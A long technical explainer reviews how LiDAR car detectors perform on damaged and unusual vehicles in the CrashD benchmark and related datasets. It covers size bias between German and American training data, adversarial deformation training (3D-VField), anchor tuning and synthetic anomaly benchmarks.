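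Hard side impacts on rare cars caused the largest relative drops, lowering the three detectors' scores by 48 to 59 percent, compared with 29 to 40 percent for the same kind of impact on normal cars. Lehner and colleagues attribute this to the weaker structure of old cars, which lets the impact move the bodywork further. In their pictures of a hard frontal or rear crash, the normal car's cabin is unchanged, while the rare car's structure is compromised. Because comparable impacts damaged the rare cars more, the effects of rarity and damage are hard to separate in the worst case.

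### Missed cars and badly fitted boxes

To find how often PointPillars failed to notice a car, which none of these scores measures, Lehner and colleagues counted its correct boxes, false boxes and undetected cars at three IoU thresholds. The table below gives the number of cars without a matching box at each threshold.

| Group | Cars | No match at IoU 0.1 | No match at IoU 0.5 | No match at IoU 0.7 |
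|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, intact | 11,657 | 110 (0.9%) | 118 (1.0%) | 3,086 (26%) |
| Normal, damaged | 11,657 | 172 (1.5%) | 266 (2.3%) | 4,887 (42%) |
| Rare, intact | 11,811 | 50 (0.4%) | 64 (0.5%) | 5,720 (48%) |
| Rare, damaged | 11,811 | 87 (0.7%) | 245 (2.1%) | 7,123 (60%) |

At the benchmark's IoU threshold of 0.7, PointPillars failed on 7,123 of the 11,811 rare damaged cars. Only 87 of these had no box with an IoU of at least 0.1. The other 7,036 had a box that fitted too poorly to count. Across all four groups, poorly fitted boxes make up between 96 and 99 percent of the failures at 0.7.

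Comparing the damaged cars with their intact twins isolates the effect of damage. Among normal cars, damage added 1,801 failures at the 0.7 threshold, but only 62 of these were complete misses. Among rare cars, it added 1,403 failures, including 37 complete misses. In both groups, PointPillars had detected about 97 percent of the additional failures but boxed them inaccurately.

Damage made complete misses more common, by 56 percent for normal cars and 74 percent for rare ones, but these increases start from very low rates and are based on small counts. Each wreck appears in several scans, so the 37 additional misses among rare cars could come from a handful of wrecks. The published counts do not show whether the misses are isolated or repeated on the same wrecks. The difference matters because a tracker can bridge an isolated miss by carrying the object over from the previous scan, but it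 has nothing to carry over if the detector misses the same wreck in every scan as the vehicle approaches it.

The difference between the thresholds is even greater for rarity. PointPillars missed intact rare cars less often than intact normal ones (50 against 110), even though its AP on the rare cars was little more than half as high. This suggests that old or wedge-shaped cars are no harder for PointPillars to detect, but that it draws less accurate boxes around them.

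### How bad a poorly fitted box is

An IoU threshold of 0.1 is very lenient. For the 5.0 m long saloon from the earlier examples, a box of exactly the right size can be 4.1 m out of place along the car's length and still have an IoU of 0.1. A planner using that box could drive into the car.

Only 158 of the rare damaged cars and 94 of the normal damaged ones had a best-matching box with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5, so nearly all the poorly fitted boxes had an IoU between 0.5 and 0.7. That range would correspond to an offset of about 0.9 to 1.7 m if the whole error were a shift along the saloon's length, or about 0.3 to 0.6 m if it were a sideways shift. A car braking for a wreck 30 m ahead would usually have room for the lengthwise error, but a car squeezing past a wreck that blocks half a lane might not have room for the sideways one.

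Damage had its clearest effect on the number of badly fitted boxes. Among normal cars, the number with a best match between 0.1 and 0.5 rose from 8 to 94 after a crash, and among rare cars it rose from 14 to 158, a more than elevenfold increase in each group. These are only about 1 percent of the cars, but their boxes are the most likely to mislead a planner.

The counts do not show whether the boxes had the wrong size, position or heading, but an experiment in the 2023 paper hints that heading may be involved. Lehner and colleagues used a program to learn which small shifts of the laser points would most degrade PointPillars' boxes on KITTI cars. Most of the learned patterns pulled one corner of the car towards the scanner and pushed the opposite corner away, so the detector drew a rotated box. For the 5.0 m saloon, a box with the correct size and centre falls below the 0.7 threshold once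 it is rotated by about 16 degrees. A crash that crushes one front corner might well have a similar effect, although the shifts in this experiment came from optimisation, not collisions.

### False boxes

PointPillars also predicted many cars that weren't there. At an IoU threshold of 0.1, Lehner and colleagues counted 4,069 false boxes in scenes with normal intact cars, 4,550 with normal damaged cars, 4,700 with rare intact cars and 4,742 with rare damaged cars. That is about 1.2 false boxes per scene, in a car park containing only cars, the ground and a few loose parts. Lehner and colleagues write that false boxes made up over 30 percent of all predicted boxes, but the counts in their table give 26 to 29 percent.

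Loose parts and crumpled metal explain few of these false boxes. The intact scenes have 8,769 and the crash scenes 9,292, only 6 percent more. Most must come from something about the simulated scenes in general, or from how a KITTI-trained network handles an empty car park. Training also affects the number, since PointPillars had only a few hundred false boxes in each group after training with 3D-VField. On a road, a false box can cause unnecessary braking, so a detector that produced one in every scene would be a problem even if it detected every wreck.

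At the 0.7 threshold, the number of false boxes for rare damaged cars rises by 7,036 to 11,778. The additional boxes are the poorly fitted ones from before, which now count as both missed cars and false boxes. This double counting is one reason why AP falls faster than the share of cars found. For normal cars, damage lowered the share with a well-fitted box from 74 to 58 percent, a loss of 15 points, while AP fell by 22 points.

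### Two details that the papers leave out

The counts depend on the minimum confidence score Lehner and colleagues required to include a box, which neither of their papers gives. The total number of boxes in each group is the same at all three IoU thresholds, so they evidently used one fixed set of boxes. They trained their detectors with MMDetection3D, a public software package, and an example configuration for KITTI in its *Learn about Configs* keeps every box with a score of at least 0.1. A cut-off of about 0.1 would fit the large number of false boxes, but they may have used a different one.

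With a cut-off this low, a wreck counts as found even at a confidence of 0.15, though a planner might well ignore such a weak detection. A stricter cut-off could raise the share of rare damaged cars without a box above 0.7 percent, but could not lower it.

Some evidence suggests that a stricter confidence cut-off would do little harm for normal, intact cars. Lehner and colleagues report an AP of 98.9 for this group at an IoU threshold of 0.5. With more than 4,000 false boxes in the list, the AP could be that high only if nearly all of them ranked below the correct ones. A higher cut-off would then have removed many phantom cars and few real ones. They do not report AP for damaged or rare cars. PointPillars may have given the wrecks equally high scores, or it may have detected most of them with scores barely above the cut-off. The published numbers are consistent with either possibility, though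 the implications for safety would be very different.

The second missing detail is whether the true box of a deformed car encloses the crushed body or keeps the outline of the intact car. The label files store eight corners for each car, together with its height, width and length, but neither the papers nor the format description explains which kind of box was used.

The choice of true box could decide whether a prediction counts as a detection. Suppose the saloon faces the scanner and a crash has pushed its front in by 0.8 m. The detector draws a box that starts at the crushed front and has the car's full original length of 5.0 m, but is 1.7 m wide, 0.2 m too narrow. If the true box encloses only the remaining 4.2 m of the car, the IoU is 0.76 and the car counts as detected. If the true box keeps the original outline, the IoU is 0.66 and the same prediction counts as both a missed car and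 a false box. Part of the measured effect of damage would then come from comparing a reasonable box with the car's shape before the crash.

It is also unclear which rule would be right. A planner needs to know the space that the wreck occupies now, which favours the tight box. But if a torn bumper sticks out a metre to the side, a box that encloses it would be mostly empty, and a detector that boxed only the body would be scored as failing. Anyone with the dataset could find out which rule Lehner and colleagues used by comparing the labelled dimensions of each damaged car with those of its repaired twin. Identical dimensions would mean that the labels keep the intact size.

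### What CrashD did not test

All the cars in CrashD stood within 40 m of the scanner with nothing in front of them, which made them easier to detect. The dataset also leaves out all background objects on purpose, so that the results depend only on the shape of the cars. The very low rate of complete misses may not hold on a motorway, where the detector has to find a wreck at several times that distance from far fewer laser points. It may not hold in a cluttered scene either, because real wrecks often come to rest against a barrier, a tree or another car, and the detector has to separate them from whatever they are touching.

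For the same reason, Lehner and colleagues advise against training on CrashD directly. A network could score well by learning that anything rising from the ground is a car.

The range of wrecks is also narrow. The detectors only had to find passenger cars, so the results do not cover damaged vans, lorries or buses. The dataset has no category for overturned or burned-out cars. An overturned car is probably a harder test than anything in CrashD, because its underside or roof faces the scanner and its wheels are in the wrong place. The 19 car models are fictional, and the scans come from one simulated sensor with a fixed number of beams. The published tests include no camera images, so they provide no evidence about camera detectors.

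Another limit is that all the published CrashD results come from detectors trained on KITTI. Lehner and colleagues also recommend CrashD for testing detectors trained on the much larger Waymo Open dataset, but they did not run that test. It would show how much of the problem comes from training on KITTI.

The detectors date from 2018 to 2020, and there are now many newer designs. The 2023 follow-up used the same networks and reported the same numbers. There appear to be no published CrashD results from other groups or for any newer detector. PointPillars and Part-A² differed by 30 points, which is a good reason not to assume that current detectors would score like either. Running a newer detector on CrashD would take little effort because the scans and labels are public. The results would be more useful if they included the confidence cut-off and the number of complete misses alongside the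 AP.

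## Why the boxes come out wrong: experiments that change size, shape and training data

In the CrashD counts, PointPillars detects nearly every wreck but draws boxes that fit poorly. To find out why, researchers have to change one thing at a time, such as the size of the predicted boxes or the shape of the cars in the training data, and measure how much of the lost score they recover. One of the clearest such experiments used only ordinary cars in Germany and the United States.

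### German boxes on American cars

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained two LiDAR detectors, PointRCNN and PIXOR, on each of five datasets and tested every version on all five. The datasets were KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo Open, the first Argoverse dataset (from Miami and Pittsburgh) and Lyft Level 5 (from Palo Alto). The team converted everything to KITTI's format, kept only cars in view of the front camera, and required an IoU of 0.7 for a detection to count as correct.

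PointRCNN trained on Waymo Open reached an AP of 85.3 on the easiest Waymo cars, those within 30 m and in full view. The same network trained on KITTI reached 11.9 on those cars. It transferred about as poorly in the other direction, scoring 13.1 on KITTI's easiest cars when trained on Waymo, compared with 82.5 when trained on KITTI.

These datasets differ in many ways, including the scanner, the weather and the streets, but Wang and colleagues concluded that the size of the cars matters most. The best-selling vehicle in the United States at the time was a Ford pickup about 5 m long, while Germany's was the Volkswagen Golf, at about 4 m. KITTI's average car is 3.89 m long, 1.62 m wide and 1.53 m high, smaller in every dimension than the average in the other four datasets.

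| Test dataset | Average car, length × width × height (m) | IoU of a KITTI-sized box inside it | AP, trained on KITTI | AP, same boxes given their true sizes | AP, trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 4.51 × 1.96 × 1.69 | 0.65 | 27.7 | 65.7 | 57.8 |
| nuScenes | 4.64 × 1.96 × 1.73 | 0.61 | 13.3 | 33.5 | 38.1 |
| Lyft | 4.73 × 1.91 × 1.71 | 0.62 | 51.8 | 74.8 | 87.3 |
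| Waymo Open | 4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79 | 0.53 | 11.9 | 77.1 | 85.3 |

The third column is the ratio of the two volumes, as for the saloon's undersized box earlier. For KITTI and Waymo Open:

IoU = (3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53) / (4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79) = 9.64 / 18.13 = 0.53

The KITTI box is 19 percent too small in length, 23 percent in width and 15 percent in height, and these errors multiply. The small box already lies wholly inside the large one, so better position or heading cannot raise the IoU above 0.53. A detector that drew average KITTI boxes on average American cars would therefore miss the 0.7 IoU threshold in all four datasets.

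A detector can't measure the whole car, because part of the body is always out of the scanner's view. Wang and colleagues found that a detector trained on Waymo drew boxes close to Waymo sizes on KITTI, although the cars there were smaller.

Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, the team tested the detectors on KITTI and lowered the IoU threshold. The scores rose immediately and levelled off once the threshold fell below about 0.4. At those thresholds, detectors trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. The detectors trained on other datasets had found the cars but drawn inaccurate boxes around them, as PointPillars did on CrashD.

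The other test corrected the sizes directly. The team took every predicted box that overlapped a true car by more than 0.2, kept its position on the ground and its heading, and replaced its size with the true one. On Waymo Open, this raised the AP of the KITTI-trained detector from 11.9 to 77.1. The Waymo-trained detector reached 86.2 with the same correction. Wrong sizes therefore account for most of the original 73-point gap between the two detectors, and everything else for about 9 points. On nuScenes, the corrected score was only 33.5, but even a detector trained on nuScenes did poorly there. The nuScenes scanner has 32 beams, and cars in the dataset have about a tenth as many laser points as those in Waymo.

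The size gap between the German and American datasets comes partly from different labelling rules. Wang and colleagues could not separate the lorries in Waymo Open's single vehicle class, so its "average car" includes some, while KITTI's car class excludes them. The effect on the detector is the same, since it learns whichever sizes the labels give it.

### Correcting the average size

The remedy that Wang and colleagues proposed, statistical normalisation, changes the training data so that its cars have the right average size. It needs no labelled scenes from the new place, only the average length, width and height of the cars there. The first step is a subtraction:

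Δ = average size in the new dataset − average size in the training dataset

From KITTI to Waymo Open, Δ is 0.91 m in length, 0.49 m in width and 0.26 m in height. The program adds these amounts to the box of every labelled car in KITTI, so a car of 4.10 × 1.70 × 1.50 m gets a box of 5.01 × 2.19 × 1.76 m. It then cuts out the laser points inside the old box, stretches them to fill the new one (here by 22, 29 and 17 percent) and pastes them back into the scene. The detector trains further on the altered scenes so that it learns to associate larger shells of points with larger boxes.

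This raised the AP of the KITTI-trained PointRCNN on the easiest Waymo cars from 11.9 to 53.3. AP also rose from 51.8 to 73.3 on Lyft, from 27.7 to 48.2 on Argoverse, and from 13.3 to 23.9 on nuScenes. The method helped much less when detectors were trained on one American dataset and tested on another, since cars in those datasets are similar in size. It sometimes lowered AP, as when a Lyft-trained detector fell from 23.9 to 21.1 on nuScenes.

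Adding Δ to each predicted box, without changing the detector, cut the AP on Lyft from 51.8 to 23.5. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to over-correction, since the detector already responds a little to the larger cars and adding the full difference overshoots. When the boxes were scored from above, ignoring height, the same change raised the score from 81.7 to 88.2, so the overshoot must have been mainly in height or vertical position.

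The team took its averages from the test datasets' own labels, which a company would not have before entering a new country. They repeated the experiment with four years of car sales figures from Germany and the United States, which gave a difference of 0.75 m in length, 0.15 m in width and 0.26 m in height. They describe the results as slightly worse, which is fair for Lyft (69.9 against 73.3), but on Waymo Open the AP reached only 22.8, so three-quarters of the gain disappeared. The width difference in the sales figures is less than a third of that between the KITTI and Waymo labels, which again suggests that much of the difference between the datasets comes from the labels and not from the national fleets.

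Further training on just ten labelled Waymo scenes did better, and the KITTI-trained detector reached 70.9. Ten scenes would very likely be too few to learn from scratch what a car is, so the detector probably mainly had to learn a new scale.

### Deforming the training cars

Statistical normalisation changes every car in the same way and leaves dents, torn bumpers and odd proportions out of the training data. 3D-VField, the training method that Lehner and colleagues published with CrashD, changes shape instead. It deforms cars in the KITTI training scenes in ways that a detector finds difficult, and trains a new detector on the results. The procedure runs as follows:

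1. Fill a car-sized box, 4.6 × 1.8 × 1.6 m, with a grid of arrows 20 cm apart, 1,656 in all. Each arrow (a vector) describes a small shift in space and starts out random, with no more than 1 cm in any direction.
2. Stretch or shrink the grid to fit a labelled car, and shift each laser point on the car according to the two arrows nearest to it.
3. Run a fully trained PointPillars on the altered scene and adjust the arrows so that its predictions get worse. Repeat this over the whole training set, always with the same grid.
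4. Freeze the arrows and train a new detector, deforming one randomly chosen car in each scene.

"Worse" in the third step has an exact meaning. For every predicted box with a confidence s above 0.1, the program computes its IoU with the true box and adds up

L = −Σ IoU × log(1 − s)

It then changes the arrows to make L smaller. A box with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 adds 1.84 to the sum, but only 0.29 if the deformation lowers its confidence to 0.3. Boxes that fit well count most, so the changes to the arrows lower the detector's confidence in its best boxes. The detector then either misses the car or picks a misaligned box. Attacks of this kind on a trained network are called adversarial.

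Without constraints, the program would soon turn cars into shapeless clouds. Lehner and colleagues therefore allowed each point to move only along the laser ray that produced it, towards or away from the scanner. A dented door changes a real scan in the same way, because the beam leaves in the same direction but returns from a slightly different distance. The method neither adds nor removes points. It limits each arrow to 30 cm along every axis and averages over two arrows to keep neighbouring points from jumping apart. The 2023 version weights each arrow by the inverse of its distance from the point. If one arrow is 5 cm away and gives a shift of 12 cm, and the other is 10 cm away and gives 6 cm, the point moves by 10 cm.

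A single grid for all cars was too weak, because a shift that moves the rear of one car away from the scanner moves the rear of an oncoming car towards it. So the team sorted the cars into 12 groups by their angle to the scanner and learned six grids for each group, about 120,000 shift vectors in total.

### What the deformed cars achieved

The table below gives the AP of PointPillars after several kinds of training on KITTI, using an IoU threshold of 0.7 for CrashD and 0.5 for Waymo.

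| Training | CrashD normal, intact | CrashD normal, damaged | CrashD rare, intact | CrashD rare, damaged | Waymo Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI scenes unchanged | 1.8 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 30.7 |
| With flips, turns and similar changes | 50.4 | 36.4 | 28.7 | 20.0 | 37.9 |
| With pasted cars as well (the baseline) | 65.2 | 43.7 | 34.1 | 22.5 | 40.9 |
| Baseline and removal of key points | 66.5 | 48.9 | 41.4 | 28.1 | 40.3 |
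| Baseline and 3D-VField | 68.0 | 52.9 | 43.4 | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Baseline and size correction | 79.4 | 72.6 | 60.5 | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Baseline, 3D-VField and size correction | 92.1 | 87.3 | 86.3 | 76.4 | 51.3 |

3D-VField improved every score on unfamiliar data and left the KITTI score unchanged at 77.1. It also helped the other two detectors, SECOND and Part-A², although it had learned its deformations only against PointPillars. On rare damaged cars, SECOND's score rose from 32.8 to 36.1 and Part-A²'s from 52.3 to 61.3. On Waymo Open, Part-A² gained 6 points and SECOND only 1.

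3D-VField helped PointPillars find rare damaged cars more than it helped fit accurate boxes around them. Of 11,811 such cars, the number missed completely fell from 87 to 7, while the number without a box that reached an IoU of 0.7 fell from 7,123 to 5,800, still nearly half the total.

The advantage of 3D-VField over simpler methods depends on the test. Lehner and colleagues compared it with an attack that deletes the 10% of a car's points on which the detector relies most. On rare damaged cars, training with this attack raised the score to 28.1, most of the way to 3D-VField's 30.4, but only 3D-VField improved results on Waymo Open. The standard flips, rotations and pasted cars had a far larger effect than either method. Without them, PointPillars scored just 1.8 on CrashD's normal intact cars but 65.6 when the IoU threshold was lowered to 0.5, so it found many of the cars but misjudged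 their boxes.

The method works only when a small share of the cars are deformed. Deforming half of the cars in each scene instead of one lowered AP on rare damaged cars to 23.6, about the baseline, and AP on normal intact cars to 54.0, well below the baseline. Deforming every car, which left no ordinary cars in the training data, lowered these scores to 14.8 and 38.3, and the score on KITTI fell from 77.1 to 59.3.

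Deformations with limits of 40 and 60 cm fooled PointPillars more often, but they also lowered the newly trained detector's KITTI score by 1 and 1.7 percent. Lehner and colleagues give no CrashD scores for these limits, so a larger limit could still improve detection of badly crushed cars while slightly worsening it for ordinary ones.

The constraints also matter. The score on rare damaged cars was 27.6 with unconstrained learned shifts, 29.2 when the shifts were limited to movement along the ray, and 30.4 with the full method. Random shifts that obeyed all the constraints scored 21.8, slightly below the baseline, so variety alone didn't help. The gain on wrecks came from choosing deformations that cause detection errors.

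### How much is size and how much is shape

For rare damaged cars, the hardest group, the baseline AP is 22.5. Adding training cars deformed with 3D-VField raises it to 30.4, size correction raises it to 48.2, and the two together raise it to 76.4. Size is the larger factor, since a single correction to the average dimensions brings more than three times the gain of 3D-VField.

The two gains are 8 and 26 points separately but 54 points together, which is more than their sum of 34. An IoU threshold can easily produce such a result. For example, if a box has an IoU of 0.55, a better size alone might raise it to 0.64, and better handling of a dented shape alone might raise it to 0.65. Both fall short of a 0.7 threshold. If the two improvements multiply, the IoU reaches 0.76 and the car counts as detected.

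Each factor's share therefore depends on which is applied first. Size correction adds 26 points if it comes first and 46 if it comes after 3D-VField. The deformations add 8 points if they come first and 28 if they come after size correction. Averaged over both orders, size accounts for 36 of the 54 points, about two-thirds, and shape for the other 18. This split is rough because the two methods do not fully separate size from shape. A 30 cm shift at the rear bumper makes a car look longer or shorter, so 3D-VField also exposes the detector to some variation in size.

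Size correction also reduces the apparent effect of damage on normal cars. At baseline, damage lowered PointPillars' score on these cars by 22 points. After size correction, it lowered the score by 7 points (from 79.4 to 72.6) on the same wrecks. Many of the boxes were probably already close to failing because of their size, so a dent was enough to take them below the 0.7 threshold. On rare cars, damage lowered the score by about 12 points both before and after correction, so average size does not explain the dents' effect there.

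However, size correction isn't a fair remedy for an unforeseen object. Lehner and colleagues took the average dimensions from CrashD's own labels, and say that this makes the method domain adaptation. No such average exists for the next wreck on a motorway. The correction also shifts all cars together, so a detector adjusted for low sports cars might do worse on the hatchbacks around them. The figures of 48.2 and 76.4 are best read as a diagnosis of what was wrong with the boxes, while 30.4 is the score a detector could achieve without knowing the cars' sizes in advance.

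The gains also shrink on real roads. With both methods, PointPillars scored 51.3 on Waymo Open at the lenient threshold of 0.5, where wrong sizes lower the score much less. CrashD's empty car park has none of the clutter, occlusion or sparse distant cars that must account for much of the remaining loss in performance.

### Sizes that nobody knows in advance

Random object scaling does not need an average size. It resizes the cars and their labels at random during training, so that the detector learns from a range of sizes. *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on SECOND, trained on a fifth of Waymo Open. The AP on KITTI cars rose from 16.4 to 41.9. But it fell from 57.4 to 49.0 on Waymo Open, and from 18.7 to 14.1 on nuScenes, whose cars are closer in size to Waymo's than KITTI's are. A detector that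 has to allow for many sizes makes less use of the typical one, which lowers its accuracy when most cars are of typical size.

Eskandar's team also changed the predicted sizes without retraining. An anchor-based detector sizes each car in proportion to a preset box, called the anchor. If the network's output stays the same, shortening the anchor from 4.80 m to 3.89 m makes every predicted car 19 percent shorter. The team adjusted the anchor's three dimensions one at a time, keeping the value that gave the best score on KITTI. SECOND's score rose from 16.4 to 66.8, and PointPillars' from 10.5 to 65.1. The networks' weights were unchanged, so the detectors must already have located most of the cars.

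Eskandar and colleagues stress that tuning the anchors this way is not a method for unknown data, since they used the test labels to do it. The tuning also corrects for more than a difference in average car size, because the best anchor was always smaller than the one used in training, even where the cars in the new dataset were larger. Nobody has explained why. They write that tuning helped every detector in every transfer, but in their own table, PointPillars trained on nuScenes scored practically zero on KITTI both before and after tuning.

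### Newer networks

Eskandar and colleagues compared nine detectors on six transfers, which changed the place, the weather or the number of laser beams. VOTR-TSD, which uses a transformer (the type of network behind language models) to relate distant parts of a scan, had the best average for cars, at 41.3. PointPillars averaged 34.0 and PointRCNN 29.4.

On the transfer from Waymo Open to KITTI, where size differs most, all nine detectors scored poorly, between 5 and 21. VOTR-TSD scored 15.8 and the much simpler PointPillars 12.8. In a separate test with detectors trained only on cars, tuning the anchors (preset box sizes) reversed this order, with PointPillars at 65.1 and VOTR-TSD at 52.6. CenterPoint has no anchors but still learned sizes from its training data, and it scored 13.9 on the Waymo-to-KITTI transfer, compared with 16.4 for SECOND.

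All of these designs are several years old. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) tested two newer detectors, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D, alongside PointPillars and CenterPoint. On unaltered nuScenes scans, FocalFormer3D's mean AP over all classes was 70.5, almost twice PointPillars' 35.9. The team then tested all four detectors against five kinds of adversarial attack and concluded that the newer ones were as vulnerable as the older ones.

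For CenterPoint on nuScenes cars, an attack that shifted points reduced AP by 66 percent, compared with 15 percent for one that removed points and 4 percent for one that added them. Moving a car's surface thus did far more harm than making it denser or sparser. Chandorkar and colleagues suggest that detectors memorise the shapes and point densities common in the training data. That would also fit the size bias, but it is an interpretation of the results that they did not test separately.

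Their attacks are also a poor stand-in for accidents, because a program chose each shift to do the most harm to detection, and crash damage isn't chosen that way. The ranking of detectors may not carry over to crash damage either. Chandorkar's team found detectors that use 3D cells more sensitive to shifted points than those that use pillars, but on CrashD, damage reduced the performance of the pillar-based PointPillars more than that of SECOND, which uses 3D cells. The study supports only the claim that a much higher benchmark score does not by itself make a detector less sensitive to changes in shape. How PillarNeSt or FocalFormer3D would score on wrecks is still unknown.

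### More datasets and more sensors

Training on several datasets should widen the range of sizes and shapes a detector learns, but the results so far are mixed. Eskandar and colleagues tested the common practice of pasting extra cars into training scenes. When they pasted Waymo Open cars into Waymo scenes, the PV-RCNN detector's score on nuScenes cars fell from 20.4 to 15.9, probably because the same shapes appeared too often in training. With pasted objects from KITTI, it scored 20.6, about the same as without pasting. Lehner and colleagues, however, found that pasting KITTI cars into KITTI scenes improved scores on both CrashD and Waymo Open, so the effect may depend on how many different cars the training set already contains.

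In another test, the Stuttgart-led team trained PV-RCNN jointly on Waymo Open and on recordings from rainy Kirkland, near Seattle. Its AP on vehicles in Kirkland was 54.2, compared with 55.5 after training on Waymo Open alone. Because this experiment concerned rain, it offers little evidence about whether joint training on German and American cars would help with a vehicle that resembles neither.

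In tests by Wang and colleagues, detectors trained on KITTI transferred worst to other datasets in most comparisons. On Waymo's easiest cars, the detector trained on Lyft scored 64.7, while the one trained on KITTI scored 11.9. All the published CrashD scores come from KITTI-trained detectors, so they probably overstate the problem for a detector trained on larger and more varied traffic data.

The evidence on cameras is indirect. Eskandar and colleagues tested only LiDAR, but they summarise earlier benchmarks that corrupted the input of camera, LiDAR and combined detectors, for instance with simulated bad weather. In one benchmark, combined detectors were the most robust and camera-only detectors the least. Another found that combined detectors rely heavily on LiDAR and fail badly when only the LiDAR data are corrupted. Neither result concerns cars with unusual bodies. A camera image might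 show that a crumpled shape is a car, but the detector would still have to estimate the length of the hidden part using what it learned from other cars.

### When the label is wrong as well

Some driving systems use semantic segmentation, in which a network gives each laser point a class, such as car, person or road, instead of drawing boxes. Such a network can give an odd vehicle's points the wrong class. It has to pick one of the classes it knows, and Lehner and colleagues note that it often does so with high confidence even when it is wrong.

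Their 2023 paper extends 3D-VField to this task and uses the arrows for two kinds of attack. An untargeted attack lowers the probability of the correct class for as many points as possible, regardless of which class replaces it. A targeted attack raises the probability of one chosen class, for example by making a car's points look like a person's, which produces training examples of that particular confusion. Many of these networks also use the strength of each laser reflection, so each arrow has a fourth number that changes this strength. Since segmentation datasets may have no boxes to hold the grid of arrows, the team took car boxes from an existing detector and drew simple upright boxes around the labelled points of people.

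A real street scene in Waymo Open contains three large vehicles, including a pickup under tow and an SUV with an open door. Cylinder3D, a segmentation network trained on KITTI scans with a class label for each point, failed to label any of the three correctly. It labelled them better after training with deformed objects. Neither CrashD nor a table of average sizes covers a towed pickup, which is intact but tilted or joined to another vehicle. Lehner and colleagues chose this single scene as an illustration, and both the scanner and the vehicles differ from KITTI's, so the errors can't be attributed to the tow, the open door or the size of the vehicles alone.

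## Other synthetic tests and how far to trust them

CrashD is one of several tests that use computer-generated rare objects. Other researchers have pasted objects into photographs, placed 3D models among real laser scans, or rendered whole streets in a simulator. The more of a scene is artificial, the harder it is to tell whether a detector failed because the object was rare or because it looked computer-generated.

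### Pasting objects into photographs

Fishyscapes, a benchmark from 2019, tests whether networks that label every pixel of a street image can flag the pixels that belong to something unfamiliar. Its makers built the largest part, FS Static, by taking street photographs from Cityscapes, a dataset with a label for every pixel, and blending in objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes cut from a general photo collection (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023, *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*). The replaced pixels are known, so nobody has to label the 1,000 test images by hand.

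The street is real, but the object was photographed with a different camera in different light. A flat cut-out also doesn't show how large the object should look at its new place in the road. Bogdoll and colleagues criticise WD-Pascal, a similar set of 70 images, because its pasted animals vary in size and are sometimes incomplete. A network could score well on such images by detecting the seam around a pasted cow. One way to check would be to paste ordinary cars into the same streets by the same method and count how often the network flags them.

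Fishyscapes also has 275 test images of real objects on real roads. The objects and streets differ from those in the pasted images, so a gap in score between the two parts would not isolate the effect of pasting. Neither part is much use for testing perception of wrecks, since the only vehicles among the pasted classes are aeroplanes and boats.

### Placing 3D models in scanned streets

Laser scans allow a more careful kind of insertion, because a program can work out which beams the new object would block. Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *LiDARsim*, built such a system at Uber's self-driving division:

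1. Cars with laser scanners drive through a street about three times. A program removes everything that moves and merges the scans into a 3D surface.
2. For each vehicle they pass, the program collects the laser points inside its labelled box over 25 seconds, adds a mirror image of them to fill in the unseen side, and turns the result into a 3D model. The library holds more than 25,000 vehicles, including some with an open bonnet or bicycles on the roof.
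3. The program places chosen models in the street and traces each simulated beam to the first surface it hits.
4. A neural network deletes beams that a real scanner would probably not have received back. Real scans have about 10 percent fewer points than the traced ones.

An inserted object therefore hides whatever is behind it and has fewer points at a distance, as a real one would.

For rare objects, the team used ready-made computer models of animals and construction equipment to produce 20,000 scans in which these crossed the road, blocked a lane or lay scattered about. They then ran a network trained on real scans to separate known from unknown objects. It found a goose but labelled a rhinoceros as a car. Its quality score for unknown objects was 54.9, compared with 66.0 in an earlier test on real scans. The score for ordinary vehicles, which serves as a rough control, was also lower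 in simulation, at 87.7 against 93.5. About half of the 11-point loss on unknown objects may therefore come from the simulation rather than the objects themselves. The remaining 5 points are hard to interpret because the real test used different unknown objects.

The mirroring in step 2 would distort wrecks. If a car's left front corner is crushed and its right one is intact, the program adds a mirrored copy of the right corner on the left, so the finished model has both a crushed corner and an intact one in the same place. Ready-made models avoid this but are less realistic for training a detector. When Manivasagam and colleagues trained a vehicle detector on simulated scans and tested it on real ones, it reached an AP of 71.6 with the rebuilt vehicles and 65.9 with 140 ready-made ones, compared with 75.2 after training on real scans. Some of the difference between rebuilt and ready-made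 vehicles may come from the smaller number of ready-made models.

### Rendering the whole scene

StreetHazards, also from 2019, was rendered entirely in CARLA, an open driving simulator. Its 1,500 test images show virtual towns with 250 different object models inserted. The training images show different towns, so a network can't succeed by remembering the background. But Bogdoll and colleagues note that most of the objects stand in places that don't matter for driving, so a network could do well on this test and still miss an obstacle in the car's lane.

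The closest of these sets to CrashD is one that Gong, Zhang and colleagues, in *SDAC*, presented in 2024. It comes from CARLA as well, with six cameras and a 64-beam LiDAR that reaches 80 m, and it sorts anomalies into three levels:

- Object level: a kind of object that was absent from training, such as a bus for a network that has seen only cars, people, motorcycles and bicycles.
- Scene level: familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, such as fog, or in unfamiliar positions, such as an overturned car.
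- Scenario level: a sequence of events that could end in a collision, such as a child running into the road.

The first two levels consist of single moments, with 1,861 ordinary scenes for training and 796 for testing. There are also 396 scenes in rain or fog, 377 with a truck or bus, 375 with small obstacles such as boxes and cones, and 297 accident scenes. In each accident scene, an overturned vehicle and a person lying on the road are directly ahead of the car. The scenario level has clips of about ten seconds each, in seven patterns.

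Gong and colleagues trained three closed-set image detectors on the ordinary scenes. Rain and fog cut their average precision over all classes from 59.5 to 35.6, from 47.0 to 29.3, and from 52.6 to 33.0. In the accident scenes, the three detectors scored between 29 and 35 on cars and no more than 0.3 on people. The 59.5 is an average over four classes, and Gong and colleagues don't give separate scores for cars or people in ordinary scenes, so the difference between the 59.5 and the accident scores can't be read as the effect of the accident.

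Their results for two networks that label pixels allow a fairer comparison because they cover the same class under all three conditions. The scores below show the percentage overlap between predicted and true pixels.

| Class and network | Ordinary scenes | Rain and fog | Accident scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, PSPNet | 93.7 | 29.2 | 37.6 |
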